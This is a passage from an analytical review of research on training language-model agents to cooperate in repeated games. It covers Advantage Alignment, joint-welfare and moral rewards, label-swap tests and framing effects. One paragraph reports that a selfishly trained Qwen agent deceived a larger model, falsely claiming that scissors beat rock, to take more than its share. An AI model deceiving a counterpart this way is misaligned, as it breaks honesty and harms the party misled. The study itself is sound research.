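2. For each round of each game, it adds up the agent's payoffs from that round to the end, discounting later ones. This total is the return.
3. It subtracts the average return from the same round in the other games of the group. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse than usual the agent did from that round on.
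4. It makes everything the agent wrote in that round more or less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Small terms added to the training objective keep the model close to its original version or encourage varied choices. Because the return includes rewards from later rounds, an agent could in principle learn that goodwill increases its return.

### Replacing each payoff with the sum

Piche and colleagues trained agents on joint welfare by replacing each agent's payoff with the sum of both payoffs, and they didn't change the rest of the algorithm. Suppose three games from the same seed produce the returns below, counted from the same round onwards.

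| Game | Agent's return | Partner's return | Agent's advantage | Partner's advantage | Advantage under the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | +7.5 | −9 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 20 | −6 | +9 | +3 |

Training on individual reward reinforces what the agent wrote in game 1, while training on the summed reward reinforces what it wrote in game 3, where its own reward was lowest.

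The last column is always the agent's advantage plus the partner's, because returns and their averages add. Training on individual reward uses A, the agent's advantage in a round, while training on joint-welfare reward uses A + A′, where A′ is the partner's advantage in that round. The partner's advantage always has a weight of 1, even if the partner has defected in every earlier round.

### How Advantage Alignment weights the partner's advantage

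Advantage Alignment also adds the partner's advantage, but its weight depends on how the game has gone for the agent so far. The update uses

A + c × A′, with c = βd × (dA₁ + d²A₂ + d³A₃ + …).

Here A₁ is the agent's own advantage one round ago, A₂ its advantage two rounds ago, and so on. The discount factor d makes recent rounds count more, and β scales the whole term.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where β = 0.5 and d = 0.9, an advantage of +2 in the previous round contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.81 to c, so the update favours actions that help the partner. An advantage of −2 contributes −0.81, so the update favours actions that hurt the partner. In the first round, c is zero because there is no history.

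In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) derived this rule from the agent's own expected return. They assume that the partner maximises its own return and chooses an action more often when it expects a higher return from it. An agent can then encourage one of the partner's actions by making sure the partner does well after taking it. This is worth doing if the action was good for the agent, so the formula multiplies the agent's earlier advantages by the partner's current one. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups by adding one such term for every other player.

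Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term averages to zero when the two players' strategies form an equilibrium, so training can still settle on mutual defection. Joint-welfare reward removes that possibility, because cooperating raises the total reward whatever the partner does.

The method needs the partner's payoffs during training, but the finished model plays without them. Piche and colleagues had to tune β separately for each game, choosing the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy play. When β was too large, agents could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

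### The three games

The first game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the example game, except that exploiting a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 4. The prompt labels the actions A and B and never names the game, because the models' training data probably includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each player values an item at 1 or 10, and both can see all the values. They submit their claims at the same time. If the claims for an item add up to more than ten, each player gets a share in proportion to their claim.

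Suppose Alice values each hat at 10 and every other item at 1, while Bob values each book at 10 and every other item at 1. They each earn 105 if Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books, and they split the balls evenly. If both claim everything, each gets half of every item and earns 60. But if Bob claims everything while Alice claims only her share of the cooperative split, Bob earns about 112 and Alice about 53.

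Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. The players divide ten coins, and each receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message before both submit their claims, and the game reveals hands and claims after the round. Each player averages 50 a round if all the coins always go to the player who values them more, and 27.5 if both always claim everything.

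### What the trained agents earned

Individual reward led to greedy play in all three games, for models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with payoffs above the greedy level but lost that advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

For the remaining comparisons, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, eight times with different random seeds. Players in Trust-and-Split must converse, so nobody can write a cooperative agent by hand, and the researchers instead trained agents on the sum of the players' rewards. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy agents follow simple fixed rules. The table shows average payoffs per round, all measured except the 127.5, which follows from the rules of the game.

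| Game | Agent | With itself | With a greedy partner | With a cooperative partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-Split | Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| Trust-and-Split | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 44.9 |
| Split No-Comm | Greedy rule | 82.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 |
| Split No-Comm | Cooperative rule | 127.5 | 68.3 | 127.5 |
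| Split No-Comm | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 82.0 | 134.0 |

The agents trained on joint reward came within 0.1 of the maximum when they played each other. With greedy partners they earned 17.5, less than the greedy agents earned with each other. Their cooperative rule, claiming every coin with the winning hand and none with the losing hand, would average 25 against a partner that always claims everything. The trained agents therefore seem to have also given up coins that they valued more than their partners did.

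In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Their average payoff when playing each other was 2.96 in one set of three runs, compared with 1.0 when the researchers set β to zero. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in this game, but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

The averages for Advantage Alignment combine successful and failed runs. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. Piche and colleagues attribute the failed runs to a numerical mismatch that caused bad updates and then garbled output. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split earned the greedy payoff of 27.5, agents from the other six averaged about 46 when playing against themselves.

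The failed runs may also explain why Advantage Alignment appears to exploit cooperators in Trust-and-Split, where it earned 44.9 and they earned 37.1. If the failed runs treated cooperators as the greedy agents did, the six successful runs earned about 43 and the cooperators paired with them earned about 44. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives about 131 for the successful runs and 114 for the cooperators, so those runs probably did exploit the cooperators somewhat.

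The method has not yet worked outside the Qwen-2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo3 7B Instruct in Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps.

### The cost of cooperating with everyone

In the example game from the first section, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 points a round with another cooperator and 0 with a defector. Tit-for-tat also earns 3 with a cooperator, but loses only the first round to a defector and then earns 1 in each round that follows. Over ten rounds, the scores are:

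| Agent | Score with a constant cooperator | Score with a constant defector | The defector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 13 |
| Always defects | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat earns only 1 point less against the defector than an agent that defects from the start. The unconditional cooperator earns 10 points less.

But the unconditional cooperator scores best on the joint reward it was trained on. It and the defector earn 40 points together, while tit-for-tat and the defector earn 22. The same is true in Trust-and-Split, where a summed-reward agent and a greedy agent earn about 68 a round between them, compared with 56 for an Advantage Alignment agent and a greedy agent. If the partner will never change, giving in to it maximises the total.

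An agent that cares about joint welfare and looks ahead should be willing to punish a selfish partner if the partner will learn from it to cooperate. Each round of punishment lowers the total from 4 points, when the partner exploits a cooperator, to 2, but the total rises to 6 a round once both cooperate.

Training two agents on the sum of their payoffs gives them little incentive to learn to retaliate against defection. Each agent's partner is also rewarded with the sum, so the partner needs no threat of retaliation to cooperate. If one of them defects by accident early in training, retaliation only lowers the reward further. Once both cooperate reliably, an agent that would retaliate behaves identically to one that never would, so the algorithm has no data that distinguishes them.

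Duque and colleagues had seen the same weakness in small networks. In a negotiation game, agents trained on summed rewards did well together but did not learn to retaliate when individually rewarded agents exploited them. The researchers also tested groups of five trained agents alongside two exploiters in an apple-harvesting game. Agents trained on summed rewards scored 0.39 per head on a normalised scale, compared with 0.94 for those trained on individual rewards and 1.63 for those trained with Advantage Alignment.

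### Partners that learn

A selfish learner can learn to exploit a fixed cooperative partner. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent on its own payoff in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to take more than its share. Sometimes it misstated the rules, such as by claiming that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Both larger models were set to use little reasoning, and they might have noticed the lie if they had been set to use more.

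The researchers then replaced the larger model with a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new learner was still rewarded only for its own payoff, but over eight runs it moved towards cooperation because it earned less by playing greedily.

Opponent shaping does not always lead to cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents based on the same small Gemma model that Tennant and colleagues used. Two ordinary learners playing the prisoner's dilemma each ended with 1.00 point a round. The researchers then made one of them a shaper, which updates only after its partner has played five 20-round games and learned from each. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, and its reward is its own total over all five games. The shaper first cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped.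 It ended with 3.96 points a round, while its partner got 0.10.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs, and report that this moved the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. When they instead made mutual cooperation the shaper's most rewarding outcome and left its other payoffs unchanged, all runs ended in mutual cooperation, with the partner still earning only its ordinary payoff.

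When the reward is the plain sum of both players' payoffs, a shaper in the example game gets 4 points when its partner exploits it, twice as much as when both defect. The modified reward keeps the shaper's payoff for being exploited at its usual low level, so the shaper has a stronger reason to get its partner to cooperate. A reward for joint success can therefore produce more cooperation from a selfish partner than a reward for joint welfare.

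### Cooperation from individual reward alone

Advantage Alignment uses the partner's payoffs in its update, so it is less clear that its agents are trained only for themselves. The derivation starts from the agent's own return, but the resulting rule reinforces actions that help a partner after things have gone well for the agent. A sceptic could say that this training builds in a conditional concern for the partner. That objection does not apply to the agent that learned to cooperate with a fixed Advantage Alignment partner, because its update used only its own payoff.

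*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents rewarded only for their own payoffs learned to cooperate without being given a reciprocal partner. The agents were small networks, not language models, trained with a standard learning algorithm on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs whose probability of cooperating depended only on the outcome of the previous round. The agents did not know which kind of partner they had and had to infer this from its moves.

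Weis and colleagues explain the result through extortion, in which a player gets its partner to cooperate while taking the larger share for itself. They tested the explanation in stages, using a second learning algorithm:

- Agents trained only against the simple programs learned to adapt to each partner within a single game.
- A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents, now frozen, learned to extort it. The adaptive agent cooperated because that was its best available reply.
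- Two extorting agents trained against each other each pushed the other towards cooperation, until both cooperated.

When the researchers told agents who their partner was, or removed the simple programs from training, the agents returned to mutual defection. The reward was the same in each case, so the shift from cooperation to defection came from changes in the partners and in what the agents knew about them.

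### What cooperation reveals about the training reward

We therefore cannot tell which reward two agents were trained on from seeing them cooperate in Trust-and-Split. We also cannot assume that individual reward always produces greedy play, because agents trained on it behaved differently with different partners.

| Reward in the update | Partner during training | Result in Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
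| Own payoff | The same model, also learning | Both greedy |
| Own payoff | Fixed GPT-OSS-120B | Exploits its partner |
| Own payoff | Fixed Advantage Alignment agent | Cooperates |
| Sum of payoffs | The same model, also learning | Cooperates |
| Own payoff plus the Advantage Alignment term | Current and earlier versions of itself | Cooperates in six of eight runs |

Summed-reward agents and Advantage Alignment agents earn different payoffs against greedy partners. This indicates that the summed-reward agents learned to cooperate unconditionally, while the Advantage Alignment agents learned to reciprocate. It does not establish that the summed-reward agents value what their partners earn.

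In Trust-and-Split, an agent can earn the maximum in self-play by reporting its hand honestly, then claiming all the coins if its hand wins and none if it loses. An agent that weighed both players' payoffs would make the same claims. The right claim depends on both hands, so always choosing the same label would not earn the maximum, but an agent can use which hand wins as a cue. An agent that responds only to the hands, with no regard for its partner's payoff, will give away its coins to a greedy partner just as an altruist would.

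## Changing the payoffs and the action labels

An experimenter can find out whether an agent responds to payoffs or to labels by changing one and keeping the other fixed. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes testing AI systems this way before deployment, by varying the payoffs and checking whether choices stay the same across descriptions with equivalent payoffs. Tennant and colleagues made both kinds of change with Gemma2-2b-it, the small 2024 model described in the first section. After training on summed payoffs, the model kept choosing the option the researchers counted as cooperation, even in a game where this was worse for both players. When they swapped the names of the options, models trained to be selfish appeared to act morally.

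### Four rewards for the same model

In each of the 1,000 training episodes, the model made five moves against a tit-for-tat program, or three against a second model that was also learning. Each episode's first prompt gave random previous moves. The table shows the four main rewards and what the model learned from each against tit-for-tat.

| Reward | What the model receives for a move | Play by the end of training |
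|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | Defected nearly always |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting if the partner cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | Almost never defected after the partner cooperated, and preferred cooperation in general |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | Cooperated |
| Mixed | Its own payoff, minus 3 for defecting if the partner cooperated last time | Cooperated about half the time, and avoided defecting after the partner cooperated |

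The utilitarian reward is a joint-welfare reward. The deontological reward enforces a norm against betraying cooperators and ignores the payoffs.

Under the mixed reward, tit-for-tat is the best rule for each single move. Defecting always gains 1 point, but it loses 3 if the partner has just cooperated and nothing if the partner has just defected. Two tit-for-tat players who start from random previous moves cooperate half the time on average, which fits the result in the table.

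The deontological reward is 0 for either move after a defection, but during training the models came to prefer cooperation in that case too. Reinforcing the word "action1" after one kind of history may have made that word more likely after any history. The preference did not fully carry over to new action names, since the models mostly defected after a defection when they later played with those names.

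Any answer other than the two allowed names received a reward of −6. The untrained model mostly failed to give a legal answer, even when the prompt told it to be a utilitarian or to follow the deontological norm. In every run, the model was therefore partly learning the answer format, and the study has no useful measure of how cooperative it was before training. Tennant and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds and left out runs in which the model never gave a legal answer, which happened in about one in six of the early runs. They had also tried other names, including letters, digits and random strings, but kept "action1" and "action2" because these gave the most stable training.

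When two models learned together, the results were similar, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and mixed rewards. The researchers also trained models against partners that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. Cooperating adds 2 points to the utilitarian reward against each of these partners, so a model can maximize that reward without responding to what its partner does.

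Tennant and colleagues then tried to undo selfish training. They trained the model on its own payoff for 500 episodes, then on the utilitarian or deontological reward for another 500. By the end it cooperated more, though less than models that had received the moral reward throughout. In later tests it played much like those models. But because the action names had fixed meanings, the retraining could have worked just by teaching the model to write "action1" instead of "action2".

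### Why the selfish model defected against tit-for-tat

A selfish player who counts later points should cooperate with tit-for-tat. Suppose the model cooperated on its previous move, so tit-for-tat opens the episode by cooperating. Over five moves, constant defection earns 8 points, constant cooperation earns 15, and the best plan, cooperating four times and then defecting, earns 16. A learner rewarded for the total would follow that plan, yet the selfish model learned to defect nearly 100 per cent of the time.

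The likely reason is that the reward for each move counted only the points from that move. Tennant and colleagues define every reward for a single time step, and their description of training doesn't mention adding points from later moves. Under such a reward, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating. They call the outcome a classic Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat, but constant defection is a best reply to tit-for-tat only if the discount factor is below 1/3. Alternatively, the model might not have discovered the benefits of cooperation within 1,000 updates, but rewarding single moves is the simpler explanation.

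This makes it unlikely that the utilitarian model cooperates to raise its own future payoff, as a patient egoist would. The selfish model trained with the same partner and algorithm but did not learn that goodwill would do this, and the utilitarian training taught nothing more about the model's own future payoff. The utilitarian model might have learned to care about the total payoff, or it might have learned a habit of choosing the label used for the cooperative action.

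### Four new games

Separating these possibilities requires changing the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games, all in the same prompt format. In Chicken, each player does best by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In Defective Coordination, they also want to make the same choice, and both prefer the option called defection. Each cell lists the model's payoff first and its partner's second.

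| Game | Both cooperate | Model cooperates, partner defects | Model defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Defective Coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

In the main test, the options had new names, "action3" for cooperation and "action4" for defection. The partner moved at random. Each model played ten games of five moves per payoff table. There were five training runs per reward, which makes 50 games for each reward on each table.

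A random partner cooperates half the time, so the best choice for each goal is easy to calculate. In Defective Coordination, cooperating produces a total of 2 points half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Defecting produces 8 points half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4.

| Game | Average total if the model cooperates | Average total if it defects | Model's own average if it cooperates | Model's own average if it defects |
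|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

A model that maximises the joint payoff should defect only in Defective Coordination. It should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, while in Bach or Stravinsky either choice gives the same average. An agent that always cooperates would therefore pass as a joint-payoff maximiser in four of the five games.

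The utilitarian model almost always cooperated, even in Defective Coordination, where each player earned an average of 1.5 points less per move than if the model had defected. No positive welfare weight can explain this choice, because defecting was better for both players.

A belief about the partner could explain cooperation in Defective Coordination only if the model expected the partner to cooperate with a probability above 80 per cent, because cooperating raises the total only above that threshold. A model trained against tit-for-tat might expect its partner to copy its last move. But the first moves in each test game followed a random history, so in about half the games a model with this belief would have expected a defection and defected too.

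Tennant and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for this result, a learned bias towards cooperation and an inability to take the partner's previous move into account. The bias fits better. A random partner's last move gives no information about its next one, so an agent that maximises joint payoff doesn't need that move to work out that it should defect in Defective Coordination. In addition, the deontological models, trained from the same base model, did respond to the previous move.

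Alternatively, the model may have been unable to use the payoff table. A model that aimed for a high total but could not compare the cells might repeat what had worked in training. The failure in Defective Coordination is therefore strong evidence that payoffs did not guide the model's choices there, but weaker evidence about what it would have chosen if it had understood them.

The selfish models may also have carried over a habit. Tennant and colleagues report that each model generally chose similarly across the five games, but a model maximising its own payoff should have switched to cooperation in Bach or Stravinsky.

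### Moral regret

Tennant and colleagues scored the models by moral regret, which is the highest moral reward available in a game minus the moral reward the model received. They calculated regret separately for the utilitarian and deontological rewards, and adjusted utilitarian regret because the highest possible total differs between games. If they adjusted it by dividing by that total, the expected scores against a random partner are as follows.

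| Game | Highest total | Regret of a joint-payoff maximiser | Regret of a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Chicken | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Defective Coordination | 8 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Even a perfect joint-payoff maximiser has some regret, because a random partner often prevents the best outcome. Tennant and colleagues found that all the trained models did better in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in the other three games. A perfect maximiser would show the same order, so the order alone is not evidence that the training generalised badly. The utilitarian model's especially poor score in Defective Coordination is the informative result.

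The deontological measure counts regret only when an agent defects against a partner who has just cooperated, so an agent that always cooperates scores perfectly. The utilitarian model therefore did as well on this measure as the models trained on the deontological reward, as Tennant and colleagues point out, without having learned anything about the norm.

### Swapped names and rearranged tables

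In another test, the researchers went back to the names from training but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" meant cooperation and "action1" meant defection. The payoffs stayed in the same places in the table.

The models kept writing the old names, as cue-followers would. The selfish model went on choosing "action2", which now counted as cooperation, so its moral regret fell and it appeared very moral. The models trained on moral rewards appeared worse for the same reason. Tennant and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the meanings of the two words so firmly that it could not reason about them with the meanings swapped.

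They had repeated the selfish training with the names reversed from the start, and the model again learned to defect, so the result of selfish training probably did not depend on the model's initial preference for one of the names. This check does not test whether the trained model was using payoffs, because each name kept the same meaning throughout the run.

The researchers also swapped the payoff table's rows, columns, or both, while keeping "action3" as cooperation and "action4" as defection. Each action kept the same payoffs, so a model that read the table correctly would make the same choices in every version.

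Most models made similar choices when only the rows or only the columns were swapped. When both were swapped, the selfish models chose cooperation as often as they had previously chosen defection, and looked more cooperative than the utilitarian and deontological models. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models had attached a meaning to the relative order of the names in the table. The models cannot simply have been choosing the bottom row, because swapping the rows alone would then have reversed their choices too.

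These results also help explain how a habit could survive the change to new names. In the main tests, "action3" had the lower number and came first in the table, just as "action1" did in training. The researchers randomised which name came first in the prompt's sentences, but they didn't change the numbering or the standard table.

### Prompts without a payoff table

Tennant and colleagues wrote three more versions of the prisoner's dilemma. One described the numerical payoffs in sentences, and the models played much as they did with the table. Another was about cleaning a shared flat, with "action3" for cleaning and "action4" for waiting for the flatmate to do it. The third named the prisoner's dilemma and told the model to assume the traditional payoffs.

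In the two versions without numbers, choices were closer to random, but the selfish models still leaned towards defection and the utilitarian and deontological models towards cooperation. In the version about the flat, this could reflect an understanding of the story, although the cooperative option was again the lower-numbered one. In the version that named the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt never specified which action was cooperation, so the apparent lean towards cooperation can only be a preference for "action3".

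The researchers also used three prompts with no dilemma. In the simplest, the model had to choose "action3" or "action4". The second added that it was playing a game, and the third also gave the opponent's previous move. When the prompt mentioned a game, most models chose one of the two labels more than 80 per cent of the time. The deontological model strongly favoured the lower-numbered one.

Tennant and colleagues consider two interpretations. The models may have extended their values to anything described as a game, or they may only have learned to choose the action name that comes first in numerical order. Responses to these prompts can't show which is correct, because without payoffs there is no joint total to maximise and no choice that a prosocial agent should prefer.

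The researchers also report that some models, including the utilitarian one, returned an opponent's "cooperation" more often than chance would predict in these prompts. A model that always writes "action3" would also exceed chance. If the opponent played "action3" half the time, the model would match it in half of all responses, while a model choosing at random would match it in only a quarter.

### The score question and the history line

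The test prompts repeated the training question about the "highest possible score in points". The question is ambiguous, as the first section describes, but this does not matter in Defective Coordination, because defecting gives the higher average score for the model, the partner and both together.

A more serious problem is that the example prompts for all five games give the same result for the previous round, in which the model played "action4" and received 4 points, and its partner played "action3" and received 0. These points are correct for the prisoner's dilemma, but the payoff tables in the same prompts give 3 and 0 for Stag Hunt, 4 and 1 for Chicken, and 0 and 0 for the other two games.

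The mistake may exist only in the published examples. But if the test program always used the points from the prisoner's dilemma in the history lines, a model playing Defective Coordination could have read that both players got 3 points after cooperating and 1 after defecting, while the table gave 1 and 4. A joint-payoff maximiser that relied on the history instead of the table would have cooperated. Repeating the test with correct history lines, or none, would remove this doubt. The mistake does not affect the label-swap result for the prisoner's dilemma, because that game's points were correct.

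### What framing does without any training

Wording also affects cooperation in larger models not trained on these games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pool that grows and is then split equally. The group gains from contributions, but each player does better by keeping the money. Each game had a neutral version and three with a moral story, about honest reporting to a business partner, users' privacy or environmentally safe production.

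The table shows how much each model cooperated, measured as the share of rounds in which it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the share of its money it contributed in the public goods game. Each figure is an average over both games, partners that always cooperated or always defected, and versions with and without a minimum payoff needed to stay in the game.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral story |
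|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral story, and GPT-4o's rate rose by 48 percentage points. A researcher who tested a model with a neutral prompt before training and a moral one afterwards could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the reward.

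These framing effects may reflect concern for people whose interests the payoffs leave out, such as users whose privacy a company violates, rather than cue-following. In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, if a month brings 100 new users, two companies that respect privacy get 50 each. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. The companies' total is 100 either way, so when its competitor respects privacy, a player who cares only about their joint payoff has no reason to do the same, but a player who cares about the users does. A neutral game and a moral one can thus differ in stakes as well as wording, and only a change that leaves the stakes alone, such as swapping two arbitrary names, isolates the effect of the label.

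### The remaining case for generalisation

Tennant and colleagues conclude that some moral strategies learned in the prisoner's dilemma generalise to other games. There is evidence for this if "strategy" means a pattern of choices. The models kept their patterns when the actions had names they had never seen in training, when the payoffs were given in sentences instead of a table, and when the rows or the columns were reversed, so they had learned more than to produce one particular word.

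The deontological models give the best evidence of generalisation. In all five games, and with new action names, they avoided defecting against a partner who had just cooperated and mostly defected against one who had just defected. This required relating their own choice to the partner's previous one, but they could have done so by matching the names, without using either player's payoff. In Defective Coordination, avoiding "defection" after the partner's "cooperation" protects the partner only as the researchers' norm defines protection.

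The utilitarian models may also have had a weak concern for the total payoff that a stronger habit overrode. The tests cannot rule this out, but they give no evidence for it, since the habit alone would produce the same choices in every game.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. Tennant and colleagues trained only one small model, which they chose because they expected many deployed agents to run on cheap hardware. A larger model might read a payoff table more reliably, and GPT-4's unforgiving play, described in the first section, did persist after relabelling. But a larger model trained on one game with fixed action names could still earn the highest joint reward by always writing "action1", without using the table.

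### Games that separate the label from the total

To teach a model to maximise the joint payoff, a training set must include situations in which following a simple habit earns less reward than calculating that payoff correctly. Shuffling the action names and the order of the table would remove the advantage of always writing one word. But if the payoffs stay the same, the model can learn to find the cell with 3 points each and choose that option.

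Varying the payoffs makes this harder, but training on all five of Tennant and colleagues' games against a random partner would still leave a shortcut. In each game, when the players choose differently, their total payoff is the same whichever of them defects. That total therefore adds equally to the average joint reward for cooperating and for defecting, so only the totals for matching choices can make a difference. A model could earn the highest joint reward by comparing those two totals and ignoring the rest of the table.

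| Training set | A shortcut that still earns the highest joint reward |
|---|---|
| One prisoner's dilemma, fixed names | Always write the cooperative name |
| The same game, with names and table order shuffled | Choose the option with the "3, 3" cell |
| All five games, shuffled, with a random partner | Choose the option that pays more in total when both players choose it |
| The same games, with some partners whose next move the model knows | None of the shortcuts above |

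Chicken illustrates the last row. Mutual cooperation gives a total of 4 points and mutual defection gives 0, so the shortcut favours cooperation. If the partner is certain to cooperate, however, defecting raises the total from 4 to 5, so a joint-payoff maximiser should defect even though the other player gets 1 point instead of 2.

Another useful addition is a game in which cooperating lowers the players' combined score. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 3 points and the partner gains 1, so the total falls by 2. A model with a habit of generosity would cooperate, while one that valued the total would defect. Economists vary the price of giving in a similar way to estimate welfare weights.

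A wider training set also requires a more capable model. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training language models on explicit moral rewards in numerical games carried over to unrelated interactive settings only when the complexity of the games matched the model's capability. The training worked with repeated public goods games but not with two-player games of reciprocity.

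## Removing the strategic reasons to cooperate

An agent that responds correctly to new payoffs and labels may still be a patient egoist that cooperates only because its partner will return the favour. An experimenter can check by removing whatever the agent could gain from cooperating, such as better treatment in later rounds, a good reputation or protection from retaliation, and measuring how much cooperation remains. Economists have long run such experiments on people. There is less evidence on language models, and most of it concerns models that act out a motive described in a prompt.

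### What each test predicts in the example game

In the example game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 3. The table shows how much cooperating once, rather than defecting, is worth to each of three players. A player cooperates if the number is positive.

| Situation | Patient egoist (w = 0, d = 0.9) | Patient mild altruist (w = 0.2, d = 0.9) | Impatient altruist (w = 0.5, d = 0) |
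|---|---|---|---|
| Long game with a tit-for-tat player | +1.7 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Known last round | −1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| One round with an anonymous stranger | −1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Partner who always cooperates | −1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Partner whose moves are fixed in advance | −1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| One round with a computer that earns nothing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Long game with a tit-for-tat computer that earns nothing | +1.7 | +1.7 | −1 |

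When players know a round is the last, they can't gain any future benefit from their partner by cooperating. A single round with a stranger also removes reputation as a reason to cooperate, as long as nobody else learns what the player did.

A partner who always cooperates cannot retaliate, but an egoist may mistake such a partner for a tit-for-tat player. An experimenter can prevent this mistake by having the partner write down all its moves before the game and telling the egoist that it has done so. If the partner cooperates in five of ten rounds, the egoist earns 25 points by always defecting and 15 by always cooperating.

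If the partner is a computer that earns nothing, cooperating with it benefits no one else. In a long game with a tit-for-tat program, the egoist still has a reason to cooperate, but the impatient altruist does not. In a single round with the computer, neither has a reason, so any cooperation must come from confusion, habit or a cue in the wording. Subtracting this cooperation rate from the rate in a single round with a person gives a rough estimate of how much cooperation comes from concern for the partner.

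The mild altruist makes the same choices as the egoist in every row, because its weight is below the threshold of 1/3 from the first section. An experimenter can lower that threshold by having the agent give up less for each point its partner gains. If giving up 1 point brought the partner 10, the threshold would be 0.1.

### People in games with a known end

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It tested a 1982 theory by David Kreps and colleagues that selfish players may cooperate early in a game of known length if they think their partner might be a genuine cooperator, and then defect near the end.

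*Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes an experiment in which each participant made 200 choices. One group played 20 games of ten rounds, with the same partner throughout each game. Another group played 200 single rounds with changing partners. Two more groups played ten-round games in which the partner might be a tit-for-tat program, with a probability of 50 per cent in one group and 0.1 per cent in the other.

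Cooperation was highest in the group with a 50 per cent chance of meeting the program and lowest among the strangers. By the end of the session, more than 60 per cent of players in all three ten-round groups cooperated in the first round. Cooperation stayed above 50 per cent for at least six rounds but fell below 10 per cent in the last round. Among strangers, it was below 30 per cent over the final ten choices.

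This pattern supports the theory, because people cooperated more when a reputation could benefit them. But the strangers still cooperated some of the time. Andreoni and Miller report that the strangers' cooperation did not decline even after 200 single rounds, and conclude that the population contains a significant number of "altruistic types".

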